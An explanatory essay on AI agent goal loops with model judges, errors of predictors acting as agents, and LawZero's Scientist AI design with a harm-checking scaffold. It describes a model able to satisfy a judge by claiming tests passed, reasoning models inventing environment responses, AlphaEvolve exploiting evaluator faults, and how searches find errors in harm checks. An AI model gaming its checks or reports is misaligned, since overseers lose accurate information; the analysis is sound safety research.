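Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, the best-known early program of this kind, in March 2023. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as an experiment that chained GPT-4's "thoughts" together to reach any goal the user set. Auto-GPT split the goal into smaller tasks and could search the web and manage files. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* called the technique "self-prompting" and quoted Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who likened one GPT call to one thought. He expected organisations of such agents, with "AutoCEOs" and "AutoCFOs".

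### Goal loops in 2026

AI companies have since built the loop into their coding tools. OpenAI added a goal command to its agent Codex on 30 April 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*. Claude Code has a similar command, which Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes in detail. The user types a condition, for example that all the tests in a certain folder pass, and this text becomes Claude's first prompt. Whenever Claude ends a turn, a smaller and faster model reads the condition and the conversation. It returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

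- If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- If the condition is met, the loop ends.
- If the condition can never be met, the loop ends and the program records a failure.

The user can add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns. The program also stops the loop if Claude keeps answering the judge for several turns without using any tools.

The judge cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude's turns have added to the conversation. It can read the test output if Claude runs the tests, but if Claude only writes that they passed, the judge has to notice that the output is missing. Strictly speaking, the loop aims at a conversation that satisfies the judge, much as the hospital manager's search aimed at a plan that convinced her. Anthropic advises users to state in the condition how Claude should prove that it has succeeded.

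In Codex, the model must check the goal against evidence, such as test results, before marking it complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the example of reproducing a finance paper. The goal was to produce the best reproduction that the available material allowed, with a report that separated exact results from approximate ones. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and trained new models, but it reported a partial reproduction because the paper did not include the random seeds or the original training data. The shorter goal "reproduce the paper" would not have made clear when to stop.

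In both tools, the same text is the opening prompt and the test of success, so it is hard to tell which one the system is responding to. The documentation for *GoalLoop*, a Strands Agents software add-on, gives an example where the two differ. The prompt is to explain how rainbows form, with no mention of length. A judge then checks that the explanation is at most three sentences long and that a ten-year-old could follow it. If the first attempt fails, the add-on inserts the judge's feedback as if the user had written it and calls the model again. The preference for short explanations comes from the judge. If the developer changed the limit to at least ten sentences, the same model with the same first prompt would end up writing long explanations.

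Repeated attempts alone can make success much more likely. If each explanation had a 40% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five would pass would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The model doesn't need to change or have any tendency to keep trying, because the code determines whether there is another attempt.

### Models that prompt other models

The judge in these loops is usually a model too, and its feedback becomes part of the working model's next prompt. GoalLoop builds the judge from the working model unless the developer chooses another one. Some researchers train a separate critic for this job. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two such systems, SWEET-RL and ACC-Collab, in which the critic learns to give the working model better suggestions, and contrasts them with methods that train a model to correct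 itself.

A model can also delegate whole tasks to other model instances. In Claude Code, these subagents can run in the background, and the judge waits while they are busy. After 30 minutes, the program lists the unfinished tasks and prompts Claude to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck.

Suppose the charity gives a coordinating model the goal of raising donations, and the coordinator prompts a second model to write letters that attract visitors to the website. If the payment page breaks, the second model will keep attracting visitors, as the charity's program did in the earlier example. The coordinator can change the prompt, but only if it receives the donation figures as well as the visitor numbers. The goal the whole system pursues therefore depends on which results the coordinator receives, as well as on the goal it was given at the start.

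### Mistaking an action for evidence

A pure predictor in such a loop treats its own choices as evidence about the world, a problem that better prediction does not solve. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize in it. If the model then has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is 50%. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not.

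Their example with five slot machines shows how this can make a system repeat its mistakes. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly careless expert who knows which machine is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on the expert's play tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

When the expert chooses a machine in the records, the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other machine, rise sixfold (0.6/0.1). A loss on that machine cuts those odds to a third (0.25/0.75). If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, both factors apply, so each losing pull of machine 3 doubles the odds in its favour. The correct calculation leaves out the factor of six.

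| Losing pulls of machine 3 | Chance that it is the best, if the model reads its choices as the expert's | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

In symbols, let θ be the best machine, a the model's choice and o the result. The mistaken calculation is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

and the correct one is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a),

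where do(a) means that the model brought about the choice itself. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. With the mistaken calculation, the system settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these it pulled the same poor machine 19 times and won only five of its 20 pulls. With the correct calculation, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three.

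Language models can make the same error with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to tell who wrote a research paper and guesses Maxwell. That guess becomes part of its next input. In its training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model repeats the claim with more confidence. In a goal loop, a model might guess that a fault lies in the payment code and then treat its own guess as a colleague's diagnosis.

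Good observations reduce the problem. If the scaffold runs a test that shows where the fault is, the earlier guess hardly matters, and Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many such settings. The error is worst when the model gets little feedback from its environment and has to rely on what it wrote earlier.

They also point out that choosing a goal is an action. A system that treats a desired result as given may infer that it is in a world where that result is easy to get. The Decision Transformer made this kind of error when it gambled for a return of 10.

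### Expecting a weaker player

A predictor can also be wrong about who will act next. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks three cards in turn, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the later cards are. If the first card is a diamond and either later card is a heart, the player loses.

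The model learns from players who choose their moves at random. One eighth of them play three diamonds and win, and a quarter start with a heart and win, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. When asked to predict a winner's moves, the model therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, although that is the better opening and the model would always follow it with the other two diamonds. It opens with a diamond too rarely because the random players usually spoiled that opening with their later moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes a system less likely to choose plans that need several good moves in a row, which is a serious handicap for an agent with a long task.

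The system can overcome this by training on its own successful games. After the first round, it no longer spoils the diamond opening, so each later round doubles its odds of getting a diamond.

| Rounds of conditioning on success | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

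This is the repeated success conditioning described earlier. Douglas and colleagues also proved that, under similar conditions, it approaches the best possible play. Their example shows that it also works because each round replaces the model's picture of the average player with one closer to the model itself.

### What training on its own behaviour changes

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems with small networks. In the first experiment, the model had to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches, one at a time. The correct setting was always the same for ten switches and varied for the other five. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so their first attempt always worked. The model could learn only the fixed part of the code, but it also learned that whoever had flipped the last switches had opened the lock.

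They then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. The gap between its forecast of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats, but its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had learned that its guesses often fail, but it could not learn the code through practice because the code changed every time. The expert records were still useful, since a model trained without them opened the lock only 0.05% of the time.

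The second experiment used noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. The first training set contained all 255,168 possible games. The researchers then conditioned the model on winning, recorded 10,000 of the resulting games and trained it on them, and did this twice. The model moved first in all of these games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Moving first, before | Moving first, after | Moving second, before | Moving second, after |
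|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Victory taken as given | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

When the model moved first, asking it to win raised its score by 0.14 before the extra training and by less than half as much afterwards. It now played fairly well even when not asked to win, so part of the preference for winning was now in the weights instead of the input. When it moved second, which it had never done in the extra games, it still played well only when asked to win.

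Ortega and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which an expert watches the model act and shows what they would have done in its place. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action, and the model learns not to mistake its own actions for the expert's. This method needs an expert throughout training. Doing the same from existing records alone was an open problem at the time.

### Long runs with real language models

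Sinha, Arun and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

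To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. Much larger models were nearly perfect with a clean history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully prevent self-conditioning.

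Self-conditioning would weaken the loop that retries an explanation until it passes. Suppose the chance of passing is again 40% at first, but each failed attempt in the context halves it. The loop then succeeds within five attempts 60% of the time instead of 92%. GoalLoop has a setting that deletes the earlier attempts and keeps only the latest feedback. Strands Agents recommends this setting when old attempts "would confuse the model rather than help it". Feedback can also raise the chance of success, in which case it is better to keep the history.

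Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Their reinforcement learning training may direct these versions towards success instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the context, so they work out each turn from scratch. Removing the history from ordinary models helped too, so the experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

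The task matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter that went up by one at each step. The counter stayed correct, unlike the running total in the earlier experiment, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it.

### How fully agents use their abilities

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure only the second. Their score is

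(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model would get 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it could. If its tower is 16.5 cm tall, its score is 0.75. This score does not penalise a clumsy model that does its best, unlike MEG, the measure in the section on tests.

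The researchers first tested the parts of each task separately to see what a model could do. In the tower task, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

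Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard today's agents try. They also left out models that reason at length, because these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, and so supplied their own evidence. The scores cover only the goal in the prompt, and a model may stop measuring because its developers trained it to finish quickly.

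*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined an agent's behaviour and internal state. The agent had to reach a square on a grid with obstacles. Its success depended on the grid's difficulty, and changing the layout without changing the difficulty made little difference. The researchers could recover a rough map of the grid from the agent's internal state, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As the agent reasoned, its internal state held less information about the map and more about the next move. This kind of evidence shows that the agent keeps track of a goal somebody gave it, but not whether the loop or the training made it do so.

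### The loop or the training?

Some of an agent's persistence comes from the code that runs the model. When the judge in Claude Code returns "not yet met", the program starts another turn whether or not the model had any tendency to continue. What happens in that turn depends on the model, which may look for a way around an obstacle or repeat the command that just failed. Reinforcement learning has rewarded today's models for finishing tasks, and could well have taught them to look for ways around obstacles.

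Comparisons with base models, which have learned only to predict text, can help separate the two. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared base models with trained assistants by measuring their entropy as they read text. Entropy is high when a model is unsure of the next token. A trained version of Llama 3.1 had much lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same questions. The base version showed almost no difference.

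One model, OLMo-3, was also tested at successive stages of its training. The base model did not distinguish its own text from that of other models. After the next stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers, it made this distinction only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to other positions, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Most of the change therefore came before reinforcement learning, in stages that did not use the model's own output.

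Another of their tests found behavior closer to planning. The researchers asked Llama to think of an item, such as a food or a sport, and explain why it was interesting, 50 times for each of eight subjects. The trained version returned to the same few items far more often than the base version did. When the researchers forced an opening about something else, the trained version's predictions of what came next became less certain. The base version's became more certain, presumably because the opening narrowed down the topic. The trained version seems to have settled on a topic before its first word.

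A model that recognises its own output has part of what it needs to avoid the slot machine error. But recognition is not enough, because a model that becomes more confident after reading its own text could hold on to a mistake more firmly. G. and Lindsey did not test agents in a loop, where the model's own text alternates with test results and files.

None of these experiments tests a base model and its reinforcement-trained version in the same goal loop. A suitable experiment would give both models the same tasks and the same judge, and compare each model's results in the loop with its results from a single call. The base model's gain from the loop would show what the code can add to a predictor. The researchers could then block the obvious method halfway through a task. If only the trained version found another method, the loop alone could not explain its success. The noughts and crosses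 experiment uses much of this design, but with one fixed game and a very small network.

### Given goals and new ones

Some philosophers would not call any of these systems agents, however persistent, because someone else set the goal. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) distinguishes goal-directed systems, which pursue goals set by a designer or by evolution, from purposive systems, which also form new goals as a result of their own history. It counts only purposive systems as agents. Its example is a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack things open with a stone to get food, and may then start trying to crack any object it finds. A Mars rover, by contrast, does not choose whether to explore.

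Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that Swanepoel requires an agent to have intentions, and with them beliefs and desires. They object that this would exclude most animals. Symons and Abumusab would give up the sharp line between agents and non-agents and treat agency as a matter of degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a line because we rely on machines, but trust agents and give them responsibilities.

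A goal loop produces new subgoals all the time, but that isn't enough to meet their condition. In the checkout example, nobody told the model to look for the slowest database query. The monkey's new goal differs from this subgoal if the monkey goes on cracking things when there is no food. We can test the loop in the same way, by withdrawing the original goal. When the programmer clears it, the program stops prompting the model, and the search for slow queries ends too because it was only a means to that goal. Codex comes a little closer to the monkey, because the model can start a persistent goal itself, although only the user or the system can pause or clear one.

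van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard an existing laboratory system, which plans and runs chemical experiments on request, as closer to a tool than an agent. They see more promise in a simulated town called Smallville, where language models play the inhabitants. Each inhabitant starts with a paragraph about its identity, stores its experiences and makes plans that depend on them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these could count as agents inside the simulation. The town's creators compared them to animated Disney characters and did not claim that their agency was genuine. The inhabitants also sometimes recalled things that had never happened, and acted on them.

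Requiring a system to form new goals seems too strict if we want to predict what it will do. A courier who delivers only what she is told to will still take another road when a bridge is closed, and anyone who wants to stop the parcel has to plan for the detour. Goals given by someone else are enough to pass the causal test. The requirement makes more sense as a condition for responsibility, since we blame a person less for an aim that somebody else imposed.

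Where a goal came from also affects how easily people can remove it. In the 2026 tools, a goal given to an agent is text that the user can read and delete. If the agent wrote a goal of its own into notes it reads in later sessions, deleting the original text would leave the new goal in place.

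## Scientist AI: a predictor kept apart from the code that acts

Training can leave a goal in a model's weights, where it is harder to delete than a goal typed into a prompt. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to keep goals out of the weights. In its design, called Scientist AI, a neural network only estimates probabilities, while ordinary program code selects the queries and determines how the estimates are used. LawZero is still building the system, so the case for it rests mostly on mathematics and informal argument.

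### Three ingredients of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, and intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a system that lacks any one of the three to be much less dangerous. For example, an intelligent system with internet access but no preferences would have no reason to use that access to bring about one outcome rather than another.

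LawZero therefore wants a highly intelligent predictor with few ways to act on the world and as little goal-directedness as possible. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a model trained only to predict text can easily acquire goals from later training or from the scaffold around it, so the design has to cover the training and the scaffold as well as the predictor.

### Separating facts from claims

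The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a 5% probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The probability that a statement is true differs from the probability that a text will continue with it, because people often write things that are false.

Before training, a program sorts the data into two kinds of record, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records only which source said what and when. For example, "The Earth is flat" enters the data as the fact that the Flat Earth Society published that sentence. The predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why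 somebody made it.

Suppose the predictor gives a 10% chance that a new pill cures colds, and is then given an advertisement in which the manufacturer claims it does. If the manufacturer would make this claim with probability 0.9 for a pill that works and 0.8 for one that doesn't, the chance rises only to 11%. If a clinical trial would report success with probability 0.8 for a pill that works and 0.05 for one that doesn't, a report of success would raise the chance from 10% to 64%.

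A language model trained on an employee's plea to keep her job learns to write such pleas. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to treat the plea as evidence about the employee instead, so it would not pick up a drive for self-preservation by imitating people.

Contextualization also addresses a weakness in the earlier proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, which let users specify that experts had endorsed a paper but not that the paper was correct. With Scientist AI, users could ask directly whether the paper's main claim is true. This works only if the predictor learns what "true" means from mathematics, code and measurements and applies it correctly to politics or psychology, where almost all the data are things people said. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption to test. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could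 not completely rule out that the meaning of these unobserved statements would drift during training.

### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor trained on good data might still learn to influence the world if training rewarded it for doing so. LawZero therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids developers from deploying several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that version might have succeeded by making the world easier to predict. Developers can still add later observations to the data for a new training run.

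Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version of this requirement with a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. People act on the published forecast, which makes any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right accurate. A predictor could forecast 75% when the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% when it is to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate, but they would steer the marker to 5.

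Their test is to swap left and right throughout the imagined future. Nothing in the past distinguishes the two directions, so a neutral predictor should give mirrored probabilities. If it gives a 75% chance of a step to the right at −3, it must give 25% at 3. The predictor that steers the marker to 5 fails because it gives 75% in both places. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that steers the marker to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor may make lopsided errors by accident.

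Critics of such designs object that a predictor either ignores the effect of its forecasts and gets them wrong, or accounts for that effect and gains a way to steer outcomes. LawZero's answer is to have the predictor estimate what would happen if the system published a particular number. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10% and 99% would both prove accurate. The scaffold would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm, and publish 10%.

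This moves the choice from the predictor to the code, but it depends on correct answers about forecasts that nobody published. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting those answers an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### A free generator and a neutral check

A system that only returned probabilities would be of limited use to a scientist, who also needs hypotheses and explanations. Scientist AI therefore includes a generator that proposes them, while the predictor acts as a neutral estimator of how likely each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to a lower standard of safety. It may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but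 trustworthy verifier can use a powerful but untrusted prover effectively.

The scaffold also uses the predictor to check whether an answer is safe to release. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then has it estimate the probability of harm if the user receives this answer and if the user receives nothing. The predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing the answer, so the scaffold withholds it.

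The formal rule measures the increase in the log-odds of harm:

log [p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log [p₀/(1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the chance of harm if the scaffold releases the answer and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. If p₀ were 1% in the toxin example, the increase would be 3.7, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. The rule assumes that silence is the cautious option. Someone asking which antidote to take needs a different rule, because withholding the answer may itself be dangerous.

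### What the safety argument proves

The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues, first posted in June 2026, is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the harm check would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialised predictors are first sorted into groups with about the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

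The proof takes only a few lines, so the important question is whether R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio illustrated this in his talk with Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The rarity of harmful predictors isn't enough to show that training won't find them, though. Strong Go programs are extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare, and training finds those too. This is why the theorem compares only predictors with the same loss, and why consequence invariance matters. Training rewards accuracy, but LawZero argues that it has no signal that would lead it to harmful predictors over equally accurate harmless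 ones. C could still be large if harmful predictors shared some feature that training favours.

Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

The argument also depends on a perfectly trained predictor being safe behind the check, but checking each answer separately does not guarantee that. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, which increases the odds by only 1%. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10 and the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. A one-in-a-million chance of harm would then become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details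 to future work.

The guarantees measure safety by what a reasoner could conclude from the training data. If the data contained no hint that a plastic-eating microbe would also destroy the insulation on electrical cables, an honest predictor could predict that the microbe is safe. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agentic scaffold. A predictor could therefore meet every requirement and still be used to build an agent.

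### From predictor to agent

An earlier proposal by Bengio and a different team, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, presented Scientist AI as a non-agentic alternative to the agents companies were building. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio said the next step after the harm check was to build an agent on the same principles. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics' past objection that such a predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now sees that ease as an advantage because companies want agents.

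His method is to ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and then to choose an action accordingly. Suppose the owner of an online shop wants a faster checkout, and counts it as harm if criminals steal from her customers. The predictor gives these forecasts for three changes to the software:

| Action | Chance that the checkout becomes fast enough | Chance of harm |
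|---|---|---|
| Store copies of common pages | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Rewrite a slow database query | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Skip the fraud check | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The scaffold could apply the rule

a* = argmax P(goal | do(a)), subject to P(harm | do(a)) ≤ 0.02.

As before, do(a) means that the system itself brings about action a. Skipping the fraud check breaks the harm limit, and rewriting the query has the better chance of success of the remaining two, so the scaffold rewrites the query. The choice changes with the code, while the forecasts stay the same:

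| Rule in the code | Action chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest chance of success, harm at most 0.02 | Rewrite the query |
| Highest chance of success, harm at most 0.005 | Store copies of pages |
| Highest chance of success, harm at most 0.25 | Skip the fraud check |
| Lowest chance of success, harm at most 0.02 | Store copies of pages |

Bengio's wording could also mean choosing the action most likely to achieve both goals at once. If success and harm are independent, these chances are about 0.50 for storing pages, 0.79 for rewriting the query and 0.72 for skipping the fraud check, so rewriting the query is again the best choice. But if skipping the fraud check were certain to speed up the checkout, its chance would rise to 0.80, and this rule would select it despite a 20% risk of harm, which a separate harm limit would still rule out.

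The predictor and the scaffold together pass the causal test of agency as long as the scaffold keeps querying the predictor. If the shop changed its database so that the rewrite was unlikely to help, and the scaffold included this change in the context, the predictor would give the rewrite a lower chance of helping and the scaffold would choose another action. Even the harm check is "a kind of agentic thing", as Bengio put it in the interview, because it withholds some answers in order to avoid harm.

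On longer tasks, the predictor may underrate a good plan because it predicts that someone less skilled will take the later steps, as in the card game described by Douglas and colleagues. The predictor's input would have to describe how the scaffold will make its later choices.

### Searching against the harm check

With three actions, an error in the harm forecast matters only if it happens to affect one of the three. A scaffold that considers thousands of proposals has many more chances to find an error. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 harmful proposals, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing the check by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is

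1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Whether the system then carries out a harmful proposal depends on how the scaffold chooses among the proposals that pass. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmless proposals, of which 900 pass. If the scaffold picked at random from everything that passed, it would pick a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. But if the harmful proposals are more likely to succeed than the harmless ones, as skipping the fraud check was, a scaffold that picks the proposal most likely to succeed will choose a harmful one whenever any passes, which happens 63% of the time.

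Bengio and colleagues reach a very different number in their own example of underestimated harm, in which a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that this harm requires the predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors with a given loss would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

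The two calculations differ because the chatbot causes the specified harm only if every check fails, whereas one failure is enough in the search. At the same 1% error rate, at least one of 10,000 independent checks will almost certainly fail. The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, and Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes.

A search could also produce the coordination that the argument assumes is rare. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which must pass the check. The generator can try several versions of each step, and each version has an independent 0.1% chance of passing.

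| Versions tried at each step | Chance that one passes at a given step | Chance that all ten steps pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

The predictor is the same in every row, and its few errors are scattered at random. An ordinary predictor like this becomes dangerous once a search can find those errors. The inequality in the theorem would still hold, but R might no longer be small.

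Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all the proposals are variations on one idea, they may pass or fail together, and 1,000 of them could be little more dangerous than one. But a generator that learns from its rejected proposals may find a weakness in far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

Bengio acknowledged in the interview that no imperfect check could withstand a fully adversarial system, but said that developers who train both the agent and the check can avoid creating such a system. In his plan, the same network chooses actions, predicts harm and estimates how reliable its own answers are. Training would keep the agent from optimising in areas where the harm forecasts are uncertain. For example, if the harm forecast for rewriting the query were 0.01 but the plausible range went up to 0.05, the scaffold would reject the rewrite and store copies of pages instead.

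This helps with errors that the network can recognise as uncertain. Confident errors are harder to handle. Bengio and colleagues expect these to become very rare with enough training, but note that any real predictor may still be overconfident about some unusual questions. A search for proposals that pass the check would tend to find those questions.

Developers can also limit the search or add another check. If a check misses 0.1% of harmful proposals, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 1%. Adding a second check with the same error rate and independent errors would reduce that chance to 0.1% even for 1,000 harmful proposals. *AI Safety* (2026), which describes a scaffold that proposes a software patch, recommends combining the predictor with controls that are at least partly independent of it. A second copy of the predictor would not be independent, because it would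 make the same mistakes.

### Objections to putting it to use

An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the proposal does not fully address what happens if it succeeds, and that it will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The way search works supports part of this concern, because a scaffold that maximises a forecast can exploit the forecast's errors, as AlphaEvolve exploited errors in its evaluators. LawZero replies that the goal and the check will at least be explicit, and that similar mathematics can cover an agent. This reply is still a research plan, since the safety paper leaves the agent version to future work and Bengio said in April that he had not yet talked much about it.

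The critique also objects to the idea of an AI that cannot model itself but can still predict the world. This objection is weaker against the 2026 design, in which the predictor must forecast the effects of its own published answers.

Another objection is that the people who set the goal could misuse the system. In the shop example, raising the harm limit from 0.02 to 0.25 makes the system skip the fraud check. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove the check entirely or tell the system to "fend for yourself". Because he now sees a technical way to avoid an accidental loss of control, he thinks it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power. His answer is for several countries to agree on how to develop AI, so that no single government or company controls it, and for society to decide how much risk is acceptable.

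For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting people to factual questions and excluding those about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A separate instance of the system would filter out dangerous questions. But a user could still build a simple agent by asking about one action after another and carrying out the one with the best forecast. The filter would then have the same problem as the harm check, with the user doing the search.

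Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. The mathematical guarantees require training a new model from scratch. LawZero plans to start by working with small models and retraining existing ones, which would be cheaper but would not provide the guarantees. Bengio expects a weaker version to be useful sooner as a check on other companies' agents. He agreed that this check would roughly double the computing cost if it had to be as capable as the agent it monitored.

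### What readable code adds

If the goal is in the scaffold, an auditor can read what the system maximises, how much harm it allows and how many proposals it considers, and can change any of these without retraining the predictor. Nobody can read or change a preference this way when reinforcement learning has spread it across billions of weights.

However, the code contains the goal only as words, which the predictor has to interpret. Suppose the predictor gives a 60% chance that "harm to customers" means only theft and a 40% chance that it also includes inconvenience. If an action has a 0.1% chance of harm in the narrow sense and a 10% chance in the broad sense, the combined forecast is about 4%, and the scaffold rejects the action. Bengio regards this caution as an advantage over designs that need a mathematical formula for harm. But Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm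 that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

A person can also read a goal without foreseeing what it leads to. The mathematicians who wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the triangle problem noticed its fault only when they saw an impossible result, though the readable code made the fault easy to fix.

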